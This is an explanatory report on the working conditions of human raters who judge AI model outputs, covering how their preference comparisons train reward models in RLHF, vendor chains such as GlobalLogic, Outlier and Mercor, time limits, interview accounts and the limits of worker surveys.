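# Human raters of AI models: how working conditions, instructions and time limits affect the quality of their judgements

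## What raters do and how their judgements reach a model

Human raters of AI models are paid to judge, compare or correct what a model produces. Many work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The companies that develop these models use the judgements to train a model towards the answers people want and to measure how good a model or product is. They mostly find raters through vendors that supply this labour, often through further subcontractors. A rater works from written guidelines, usually under a time limit. Many raters say that vague guidelines, little training and short deadlines make their judgements unreliable. The harm an unreliable judgement can do depends on what the rater produces and how it is used.

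### The tasks

In a preference comparison, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better, and usually by how much. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly published collection of comparisons, raters chose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with a seventh option for pairs in which neither response was valid. The scale had no midpoint, so a rater who saw no difference still had to favour one response. Meta's raters used four grades of preference, from marginally to significantly better, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

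Raters also score single answers against guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's contractors did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors marked each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality, then answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice.

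Fact-checking is a narrower task, in which the rater tests whether the claims in an answer are true. One worker on Google projects said she does this all day at five minutes a task. She was interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

Other raters also edit the answers they judge. Meta's raters could edit the answer they had chosen, so the company could rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Other work involves writing prompts meant to make the model fail. Developers call this red-teaming when the aim is to draw out harmful, biased or false output. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on the vendor Mercor, describes similar work by doctors, lawyers and mathematicians, who write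 problems in their own fields that are hard enough to draw a wrong answer from the model and then correct that answer.

A newer task is to write the marking scheme. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on Mercor's workers, a former journalist called Katya describes a project with several hundred workers. They wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

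Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these tasks than in others. A second person can look up a date, but there is no reference answer for a preference between two sound answers, and a careless choice is recorded in the same way as a careful one.

### One comparison, from the screen to the model

Raters' comparisons reach a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

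Ouyang and colleagues reproduce a screen on which the rater ranks several summaries of research on parrots from best to worst, with ties allowed. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt because a single ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine.

Suppose the rater ranks the mimicry summary, A, above the number summary, B. This choice is stored as a short record containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this format and cautions that such data are judgements made under instructions and time pressure, and do not have the same standing as labels in a mathematical dataset. The record does not show how long the rater took or which sentence of the guidelines was unclear.

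The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the form that *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) gives, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

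If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give about 73%.

Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the choices raters made. It does this by minimising a penalty, which for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. The resulting change to the scores is proportional to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A choice that goes against the current scores therefore changes them nearly three times as much as one that fits them, whether the rater spotted a real flaw or clicked in a hurry.

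The formula allows for some inconsistency. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the labels as samples from a population's preferences, with random noise of a particular shape added to the scores. Random errors fit this description reasonably well because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic errors do not fit it. If raters short of time tend to favour whichever answer looks more thorough, the reward model learns to treat the appearance of thoroughness as quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual preference formula does not account for human factors, and proposes a separate model of how annotators behave.

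Developers clean the data before they use it. The HelpSteer3 team collected three to five judgements on each pair of answers, dropped any pair that a rater had called invalid, and kept the three judgements closest to one another. Meta trained on pairs where the rater had marked one answer as better or significantly better, and discarded pairs the rater had found similar. These procedures remove accidental clicks and near-ties, but they would not remove a bias that all the raters share.

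Close calls also become more common as models improve. Meta collected over a million comparisons for an earlier model in 14 weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose steeply from batch to batch, because raters were increasingly choosing between two good answers. A time limit that suited the first batch may well have been too short for the last, although the paper does not give the limits.

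In the final step the raters drop out. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, they subtracted a penalty, so that the quantity to be maximised for a prompt *x* and an answer *y* was in essence

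$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model thus stands in for the raters on answers no rater ever read, and whatever it has taken from their comparisons, sound or not, goes along with it. Some developers, Meta among them, also fit the language model to the comparisons directly, by a method called direct preference optimisation. The raw material is the same.

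In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as now only one component of this stage of training, alongside training on example answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses results that can be checked automatically. Code can be checked this way because a program either runs or fails. RLHF is still used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. Most professional work has no automatic test, so AI companies now pay specialists to write detailed standards for a good financial analysis or a good piece of advertising copy, as 凤凰网 explains. Human judgement then enters training through these standards, and a badly written criterion can affect every answer that a developer marks by it, whereas a bad preference comparison affects one pair.

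### Ratings that train and ratings that measure

Kirn Gill II rates search results for Google through the vendor Telus. He told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs the same query through two versions of its search algorithm and he ranks the results side by side. On the screen this looks much like a preference comparison for RLHF, but it is an evaluation rating, which helps a company decide which version is better, rather than a training rating like the parrot ranking.

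Errors in training ratings affect how the model behaves for everyone who uses it, while errors in evaluation ratings misinform the company, which may then release the worse of two versions or overlook a defect. Random errors are fairly harmless when an evaluation compares two versions. If raters truly prefer the new version 60% of the time and a tenth of all ratings are coin flips, the measured figure is 59%. Even if half are coin flips, it is 55%, and with enough ratings the better version still comes out ahead. A shared bias, such as a preference for longer answers, can put the wrong version ahead, and collecting more ratings will not correct it.

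Guidelines may also differ between training and evaluation. When OpenAI's contractors rated answers for training, they put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, "since this is what we really care about". A rater comparing the same two answers could therefore correctly choose one under the training guidelines and the other under the evaluation guidelines.

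When the same people rate outputs for both training and evaluation, the evaluation can just confirm the habits they passed on to the model. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this by hiring a separate group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. That is decent evidence that the preference didn't come from a quirk of the original team, but weaker evidence that it didn't come from a fault common among raters, because the second group came from the same vendors.

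Raters often cannot tell how their work will be used. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for; her managers spoke only of "the client".

### The contracting chain

Several companies can stand between a rater and the company that develops the model, as in Google's arrangement with GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google. Some raters work for GlobalLogic directly, and others work for staffing firms that supply people to it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity counted at least seven such firms. Fraizer found that workers hired through these firms earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues, after the firms had taken their share. Google told him that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for employment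 conditions.

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Some, such as Telus and Appen, are outsourcing firms that employ or contract their workers. Others, such as Mercor and Scale AI, are platforms where a large pool of people take work by the project or task. Silva relied on public documents because the companies seldom disclose their suppliers, and the list is probably incomplete.

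Silva argues that AI developers shape raters' working conditions through pressure on prices, tight deadlines and the threat of moving a contract elsewhere. The argument rests largely on vendors' dependence on their clients. A single client can account for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, while each big client uses several vendors. When Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, citing efficiency, Appen lost about 30% of its revenue. A year earlier, American raters on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client has little room to ask for longer deadlines, but revenue shares don't show who set the time allowed for any particular task. The evidence on that comes from workers. One who worked on GlobalLogic's Google projects through the staffing firm Digitive recalled the head of the rating projects telling raters at a meeting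 to get their times down, because the company had not yet won the next project. If the account is right, the vendor was offering its raters' speed as part of its bid.

### Timers and check tasks

Vendors and clients usually set raters' pace with an average estimated time (AET), the time they allot to a task and use to measure a rater's speed. A timer runs while the task is open. A Telus rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, as far as she could tell, she earned nothing for minutes beyond the AET. At the $14 an hour that Telus raters mention, a task with a five-minute AET would then pay about $1.17, and a rater who took ten minutes to finish it would earn $7 an hour. On some projects on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, the task expired when the time ran out, and the worker lost all pay for it.

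Items within a project differ in length, so an AET that is accurate for the average item is too short for the long ones. A former Outlier worker described projects with a five-minute turnaround in which some items were as long as an essay.

Vendors monitor quality as well as speed by mixing check tasks, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. A Telus rater reported being scored every week on such tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker said raters had to be 97% accurate. Check tasks suit fact-checking but are less reliable for preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that there is typically no true label when raters may legitimately differ, so a check task on preferences measures agreement with whoever wrote the key. The finished model's performance can't be used to judge a rater instead, because it is measured late and reflects the work of everyone involved. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT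 contractors partly by their agreement with its own researchers on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text, with a soft threshold of 75%. Such a test will catch someone who clicks at random, but it also counts against a careful rater with a defensible minority view.

### The raters in 2026

Raters range from people paid by the task to senior professionals. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report, describes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who interviewed such workers from 30 countries, told AFP that most are between 18 and 30 and live in low-wage countries. American generalists earn more, though still not much, with a median of $15 an hour in the union survey. GlobalLogic started generalist raters at $16 an hour and paid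 $20 or more for the same kind of work to "super raters", who usually held a master's degree or doctorate.

Specialist rating work has grown quickly. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. According to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, Mercor puts its average pay at about $105 an hour, with about $50 for general tasks such as reviewing AI search results, while its competitor Surge AI has advertised up to $1,000 an hour for partners in venture capital firms. Four million dollars among 30,000 people is about $133 each per day, or roughly an hour and a quarter of work at $105 an hour, so either most of these contractors work part-time or a minority do most of the hours. Dagens PS gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers across the wider American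 market, a figure Mercor compiled from job sites.

The Turkish news site Bianet reported in October 2026 that the people on these platforms include laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and employees working a second job in the evenings. Futurism mentions a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, and a motoring journalist who was laid off in 2024 and now critiques AI-written news articles.

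Raters with higher pay and better credentials also work under time limits. Bianet spoke to a communications consultant, identified as Victoria, who was rating for a leading AI laboratory through one of these platforms. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she and her colleagues lost their pay on any assignment that ran over.

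## What raters say in interviews

Journalists have interviewed raters about their deadlines since at least 2023, when Bloomberg spoke to anonymous contractors at Appen and Accenture. The contractors reviewed answers from Bard, Google's chatbot (later renamed Gemini), for as little as $14 an hour. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, they described a frantic pace and gave Bloomberg internal training documents containing Google's complicated instructions. Later accounts cover more vendors, more countries and better-paid people, such as the television writer Ruth Fowler, whose story Longreads (2026) excerpted.

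Many of the complaints are about late wages and sudden dismissal, which matter a great deal to the raters but reveal little about the ratings. Other complaints are about problems that can affect the ratings directly. A rater who runs short of time may skip a fact-check, and one who doesn't know the subject may guess. If the rules keep changing, two raters may judge the same answer by different standards.

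### Too little time to check

The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, from June 2024, draws on half a dozen people who had graded and corrected Gemini's answers for GlobalLogic. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, said that with a team of four she completed 12,000 items in four days. If four people shared the work equally and worked eight hours a day, they spent about 38 seconds on each item. Another worker, in written testimony that seven colleagues also signed, put the pace at close to a thousand tasks a day, or about 29 seconds each.

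That pace may be too fast for some tasks but not others. A rater can spot an offensive word in a few seconds, but a factual question takes longer. Mihai's colleague Hayes Hightower Cooper was working on an answer about which of two Indian cricketers was better. Gemini had first chosen Rohit Sharma for his batting average and then Virat Kohli for the matches he had won. Checking those figures properly would take minutes. The Monitor does not say whether Mihai's 12,000 included questions like this, so her figure shows how fast the team worked but not that anyone skipped a check.

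Allison Harbin, who has a doctorate in English, alleged that Reddit comments and YouTube videos counted as valid sources during her six months on the project. She also said that she and other academics approved inaccurate answers because they needed the money. GlobalLogic's executives did not respond to the Monitor's request for an interview.

Outlier's raters describe a different kind of pressure, because they can lose pay if a task takes too long. Two reporters contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 in depth for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* (2025). Most worked for Outlier or its competitors, writing prompts or evaluating answers. A language specialist in western Europe said that most tasks with a one-hour limit were too hard to finish in that time. When the time ran out, workers could abandon the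 task or continue at a lower rate. Some projects had a second limit, after which workers earned nothing for the task at all.

An American teacher with a doctorate described having spent two hours reworking a document when the system flagged two problems to correct before the time ran out. The teacher fixed one but could not find the other, and faced losing all payment for the task. Under such a rule, a rater is better off submitting whatever the system will accept than finishing a better answer a minute late.

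Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch's allegations of wage theft but did not answer its specific questions. Its parent company, Scale AI, told AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Outlier workers gave AlgorithmWatch much lower estimates: about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These estimates include time spent on unpaid work such as training and meetings, so they could be consistent with Scale's claim if Scale counts only paid hours.

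Victoria, the communications consultant whose client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for overruns, told Bianet that the project's workforce tripled at about the same time. New tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted, and her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks. She guessed that the client wanted to make sure no task sat idle. A rater in her position has a reason to claim a task before reading it closely, and to finish it quickly in case another appears.

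Specialists at Mercor gave similar accounts to Josh Dzieza, who interviewed dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, according to Longreads. Nearly everyone he asked about Mercor said that a project's demands grew while the time allowed shrank. One retail specialist's target fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. Chris, a former reality-television writer, was so worried about losing his place that he switched off the time-tracking software while he read the instructions, and he worked unpaid when he went over the target. This cost him money and made the task look quicker than it was. If enough raters do the same, a target that is too short will look comfortably achievable in the vendor's records.

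Mercor replied that the work was project-based and could pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. This reply addresses the complaints about job security but not those about shrinking time limits.

Not everyone who checks facts for an AI company describes this sort of haste. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* interviewed four journalists who had taken such work. One of them, Khaleda Khan in Canada, worked on xAI's chatbot Grok for six months. Much of her work was tracing how the model had arrived at an answer and correcting it when it made things up, especially about politics, crime and breaking news. She said she used her journalistic skills every day, and that the person who hired her had been a reporter too. The account gives no task times.

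### Subjects the rater does not know

Many of the GlobalLogic raters covered more than five subjects a day, according to the Monitor. Besides cricket, Cooper dealt with questions about the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mould and whether women should be allowed to have children. He rated answers on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things. As a former teaching assistant in English, he could judge the grammar of an answer about petri dishes, but he would have to look up the subject to judge its content. Cooper did not say that he guessed, but unfamiliar subjects combined with the pace his colleagues described create that risk.

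The same problem can arise among the people who review raters' work. Raters sometimes disagreed about how Gemini should word its answer to a sensitive question, such as why white people can't use a particular racial slur. Harbin said that the people who settled these disagreements were not ethicists themselves. A reviewer's mistake in settling a disagreement can do more harm than a single rater's mistake, because the whole team may follow it.

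Training could make up for some missing knowledge, but Outlier's contractors often had to train without pay. John, a British doctoral student in literature, told AlgorithmWatch that in three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, that averages $11.25 an hour. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told AlgorithmWatch that most of what workers learn in training is useless outside the project. A rater who expects the project to disappear therefore has little reason to study its guidelines closely.

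Raters can also have very little time to prepare. Katya, the former journalist who wrote marking schemes for Mercor, was later offered work rating chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The offer came by email at half past six on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call to follow 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she could not stay awake.

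Specialist projects avoid much of this problem by giving people work in their own field. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who works for Mercor in the evenings. She writes instructions for a model to do social-work tasks on fictional cases, such as compiling a pupil's developmental history from interviews, school records and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's answers. Kozak has more than a decade's experience of such cases, so she probably doesn't have to guess.

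Developers that pay for expert judgement may still get it from tired raters. Melania Poonacha, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, told El Cronista that she works 50 to 60 hours a week on night shifts and adds about ten hours for Mercor on her days off. She did not complain about the hours, and nothing in her account suggests that they make her judgements worse.

### Rules that change or go unexplained

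Complaints about guidelines go back some years. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes assignments that often began with ambiguous instructions, given to workers who did not know the client or the purpose of their labels. Raters who don't know the purpose have only the wording to go on when they apply a vague rule about tone, for example. Knowing that an answer was meant for schoolchildren would help them interpret the rule.

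The wording also kept changing on Victoria's project. She told Bianet that team leaders rarely answered contractors' questions about faulty tasks or new guidelines, and that some had posted "No DMs!" on their profiles. Her colleagues worried that they would lose their jobs over a single badly rated task or an update they had missed at midnight.

A missed update can also damage the data. Suppose a client tells raters to mark down long answers, but only half the raters read the message. Two careful raters can then choose opposite answers to the same prompt, each correctly applying the rule they know. Their disagreement looks the same as a difference in taste, and a developer who treats it as random noise will miss the cause. Tripling the workforce while the rules are changing is likely to make the problem worse, because the newcomers have no experienced colleagues with time to explain the changes.

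Chris had a similar difficulty at Mercor. When he asked for guidance on the project's Slack channel, he got a picture of a dog rolling its eyes and the advice to use his judgement. But he said a wrong judgement could get him fired. Raters in that situation may each follow their own instincts, which produces scattered errors. They may also try to guess what reviewers want, which produces a systematic error if most of them guess alike.

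People in the industry told Dzieza that some of the changes happen because a developer buys a batch of data, sees how it affects the model and then asks for something slightly different. The new instructions often make each task longer, so the vendor's original quote is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or presses workers to go faster. On this account, new rules and shorter deadlines tend to arrive together, when raters most need time to learn. A senior employee of one data company added that clients don't keep vendors informed either, sometimes because the clients do not yet know what data they need.

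Frequent moves between projects add to the problem because each project has its own rules. Fowler was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change", and Longreads reports that other companies said roughly the same. But notice that a project is ending would not help a rater understand the next one's guidelines.

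Bianet's other interviewee, Deniz, spent two years on one project for the Russian company Yandex, in a team of 30 whose leaders he came to trust. Then the whole team learned by email, without warning, that the project was over. Yandex pays its specialists much less than Mercor or Outlier does, but is known for stable work and good supervision. While the project lasted, Deniz had the continuity that Victoria lacked, at lower pay, which is a reason not to take a high hourly rate as a sign of good working conditions.

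### Raters who are content

When raters praise the work, they mostly mention money and flexible hours. Kozak earns as much from 20 hours a week at Mercor as from 40 hours with the school district. Khan and Darius Osborne, an American who checks AI-generated videos for Meta, told Reuters Institute that the work paid better than journalism. One Outlier contractor liked choosing when, how and for how long to work.

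Others have mixed feelings. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Katie Williams, a video editor in Houston who had worked for Mercor for about six months, joked that she was training AI to take her job and said that colleagues felt they had few other options. Mercor's spokeswoman said that many of its experts feel a responsibility to pass on their knowledge so that the models give accurate answers. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) reports that four people who had worked for Uber's AI-training business earned more there than in similar jobs, but also describes chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals.

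These accounts suggest that not all raters are miserable, but they reveal little about the quality of their judgements, since raters can be careless or scrupulous whatever their pay or mood. Osborne is glad of the steady income but feels that he uses none of his journalistic skills. Bisma Farooq, who worked for Invisible Technologies in India and was paid by the task, found competing for assignments exhausting and felt that her ability to think declined. Her account is more relevant to quality because it concerns her own judgement, though she gave no example of a resulting mistake.

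### How much weight the accounts can bear

Few people have been interviewed compared with the 30,000 contractors whom Mercor alone pays. AlgorithmWatch's set of about 50 interviews is among the largest, while the Monitor spoke to six people and Bianet's account relies mainly on two. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre in Australia has spoken to ten data workers in China and Australia so far. The same people can also appear in several articles, so counting articles would exaggerate the number of people interviewed. For example, Williams and a motoring journalist whom Mint interviewed appear to be the two Mercor workers in the Futurism piece.

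The interviewees are not a random sample either. Some GlobalLogic raters were campaigning for better pay when the Monitor spoke to them. About 120 had joined a WhatsApp group, and a petition included testimony from eight. Two of Bitter's four interviewees had recently lost their jobs. The union study also includes interviews, conducted to support the case for better conditions. People with a grievance have more reason to talk to reporters, who have more reason to quote striking cases than dull ones. The accounts may still be accurate, but the share of interviewees who complain can't be used to estimate the share of all raters who would.

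The raters who depend most on the income may be the least willing to speak, for fear of losing work, so interviews could miss some of the worst conditions as well as some of the best. Outlier makes its workers sign secrecy agreements, and one worker says it forbids them to discuss who the client might be. Secrecy also makes accounts harder to check. Bianet names neither Victoria's vendor nor its client, so neither company can confirm or dispute her account. Harbin, Mihai and Cooper gave their own names and that of their employer, GlobalLogic, which had a chance to reply.

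Raters see only part of the process. Mihai could count the items her team finished, but she could not know whether Google collected several ratings of each, discarded outliers or used the batch at all. A hurried judgement does not harm the model if the developer discards it. Raters may also be unaware of their own systematic errors. Someone who always prefers the longer of two answers will probably describe each choice as sound. Interviews are therefore better at revealing faults that raters notice, such as skipped checks and unanswered questions, than biases they share.

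Raters' accounts are good evidence about what they experience directly, such as whether their pay stopped when the timer ran out or whether anyone answered their questions about the guidelines. One credible witness is enough to show that a practice exists, and similar reports from unconnected workplaces make it less likely that a single bad manager is to blame. Two Outlier workers on different continents confirmed to AlgorithmWatch that work past the time limit was unpaid. Victoria described the same practice on her project, and the Telus rater in the union study believed that it applied to her. Victoria's unnamed vendor could be Outlier, so these reports come from two or three companies.

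## What surveys of raters found

Interviews show that some raters have too little time or training, but not how many. In a survey, researchers ask everyone the same questions, so they can report what share of respondents gave each answer. Those shares are useful if the people who answer resemble those who don't. The fullest survey of American raters is a 2025 study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which is also the source of several accounts earlier in this report. Between April and July 2025, the two organisations surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them on Zoom for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median time with their current employer was one year.

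Four of the results bear on the quality of ratings:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether the employer clearly states the metrics for staying in good standing | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| Average estimated times (AETs) | 69% work to them; more than half of these say they are often too short for accurate work |
| How effective training was | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
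| How often tasks arrive that the worker lacks training for | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least once a month 37%, never 13% |

### Metrics and time limits

The question about metrics concerned the targets workers must meet to keep their jobs. It did not cover whether the guidelines for judging answers were clear, and the study gives no figure for that. A rater may know exactly how to compare two answers but not know what score would get her suspended. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended at some point.

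Unclear targets can affect the ratings if raters start guessing what reviewers will accept. One worker who had worked on several platforms asked how anyone could improve when nobody explained why a task had failed. A former Outlier worker, an expert in business, described being marked down by a reviewer who was not an expert in the subject. Because appeals took time, managers told workers to raise their average by submitting more good work instead. If the reviewer was wrong, the mistake went uncorrected, and the worker had a reason to repeat it in later tasks.

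The complaint about AETs comes from a smaller group than the figures may suggest. More than half of the 69% of raters who have AETs made it, which is at least 35% of the whole sample, and the study gives no exact share. More than 60% said that they escalate or skip tasks at least once in a while because the AET is too short, and 33% do so every week. The study does not specify whether these percentages cover everyone or only the people with AETs, but they are still useful because they describe what raters do as well as what they think. A rater who skips a task avoids rating it badly, and the task may then go to a colleague who knows the subject better or to one who is less careful about taking enough time.

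In the interviews, the Telus rater who believed she was not paid for time beyond the AET gave the example of checking a YouTube video for rule-breaking. The video could last three hours, but the AET was five minutes, enough to watch less than 3% of it. A former Outlier worker described having two-hour slots to make a model fail and earning nothing if it didn't. The time needed depended more on the model than on the worker's speed, and a worker close to the limit had a reason to report a trivial failure as a real one.

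A contractor at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, called the AET "the almighty driver". She said managers often knew an AET was wrong, but raters got no clarification until they were halfway through the task. Raters also could not tell how their speed compared with their colleagues', so some pushed themselves until they burned out. In another interview that the study quotes, Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater and union member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because an hour of independent research would take too long.

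### Training and changing instructions

The study's summary and the press release, Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), both report that 87% of respondents are "regularly assigned tasks for which they are not adequately trained". That figure includes everyone except the 13% who answered "never", so it counts the 37% who chose "sometimes", meaning at least once a month, and a further 4% whose answers the study does not give. "Regularly" fairly describes only the 46% who get such tasks several times a week or more.

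These percentages also don't show the share of ratings at risk. A rater who works the median 29 paid hours a week on five-minute tasks completes about 1,500 a month. One unfamiliar task a month would hardly matter, and even three a day would be only about 4% of the work. For someone whose tasks take an hour each, three a day would be about half. The study does not publish the figures needed to tell these cases apart, and the survey may not have collected them.

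Many raters received tasks their training had not prepared them for, yet 64% of raters found the training at least moderately effective. A Telus worker's experience may explain why. His training covered ordinary tasks but not the complicated ones he got several times a week. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas described almost no training. Raters there had to meet their 97% accuracy target with Google Docs that did not cover the range of answers they saw. The problem may have worsened in late 2024, when Google decided that raters should judge the parts of a specialised answer they understood instead of passing it on.

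Unpaid training gives raters another reason to prepare less. In total, 26% of respondents said they were not paid for training time, as did 56% of independent contractors. A WeLocalize rater in Ohio said employers "suggest" training to avoid paying for it.

The strongest complaint about instructions came from an AI fact-checker in Florida, who wrote that projects often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, wasting hundreds of hours of paid and unpaid work. The fact-checker's "guess" was that poor instructions cause 75% of all poor or unusable work. Measuring that share would require sampling rejected work and establishing whether each item was wrong because of bad instructions, haste, ignorance or faulty review. A single worker doesn't see enough of the rejected work, or the reasons for it, to do this. The account of repeated revisions is much better evidence, since the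 fact-checker had to work through them.

### Who answered the union survey

AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. This was a practical way to reach people whose employers are scattered and whose contracts often forbid them to discuss their work. But the sample was not random, so the usual margin of error (about eight points either way for a share of 46% among 160 people) does not apply. The real uncertainty is larger and depends on who chose to respond.

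A modest difference in willingness to respond could change the results a great deal. Suppose that only 25% of American data workers get tasks they lack training for several times a week, and that these workers are two and a half times as likely as the rest to fill in the survey. The share among respondents would then be

$$\frac{0.25 \times 2.5}{0.25 \times 2.5 + 0.75 \times 1} \approx 0.45$$

which is almost exactly what the union found. Nobody knows whether the difference was that large, or even whether it ran in that direction.

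TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* may favour complaints. According to its opening page, the results would inform policy ideas and support organisations "working to build worker power", so a contented rater had little reason to continue. People who had left their jobs within the previous six months could also take part. They may have been freer to speak than current workers, and some probably had more to complain about.

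Many respondents may not have been raters. The survey was open to anyone in the American tech industry whose job involved data for AI systems, including content moderators. Respondents' job titles included search quality rater, AI trainer, content writer and data aggregator. The study does not break down the answers by type of work, so it doesn't show what share of people doing preference comparisons find their AETs too short.

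The text also contains some small errors. It describes 31% as "nearly a quarter", gives the total of 63% and 26% as 86%, and puts independent contractors at 19% of the sample in one place and 23% in another. These don't affect the figures on metrics, time or training, but they are a reason not to base an argument on a difference of a few percentage points.

### Other surveys

Raters on a different kind of platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), were much happier with their time limits. MTurk is a marketplace where researchers and companies post small tasks for anyone qualified to take. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed its workers for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* and kept about 150 of the 207 responses they received. Overall, these workers considered the timers and time estimates on their tasks well calibrated.

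The two results need not conflict. MTurk workers choose their tasks and can leave one that looks too long for the money, whereas many raters at Telus or GlobalLogic do whatever tasks they are given. Huang and colleagues also posted their survey as a task on MTurk, and their sample was the first 207 people to take it. That method favours frequent users of the site and misses people who have stopped using it. The union survey was open to people who had recently left.

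Even the MTurk workers objected to some uses of timers. One described the frustration of working conscientiously on a task and then finding that the time to submit it had expired. Others disliked minimum times, which clients set to catch people who rush. When a task has a minimum time, 41.5% said they spend the extra time on other things before submitting. A client who sees a long completion time may therefore mistake a quick judgement for a careful one.

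The MTurk results on instructions are closer to the union's. Nearly a third of the workers (31.6%) said that the difficulty of understanding a task affects how much effort they put into it. Workers often found subjective ratings confusing, and 69% wanted to know the purpose of such questions, more than wanted any other information. Raters who compare chatbot answers for an unnamed client often don't know the purpose of the questions they answer.

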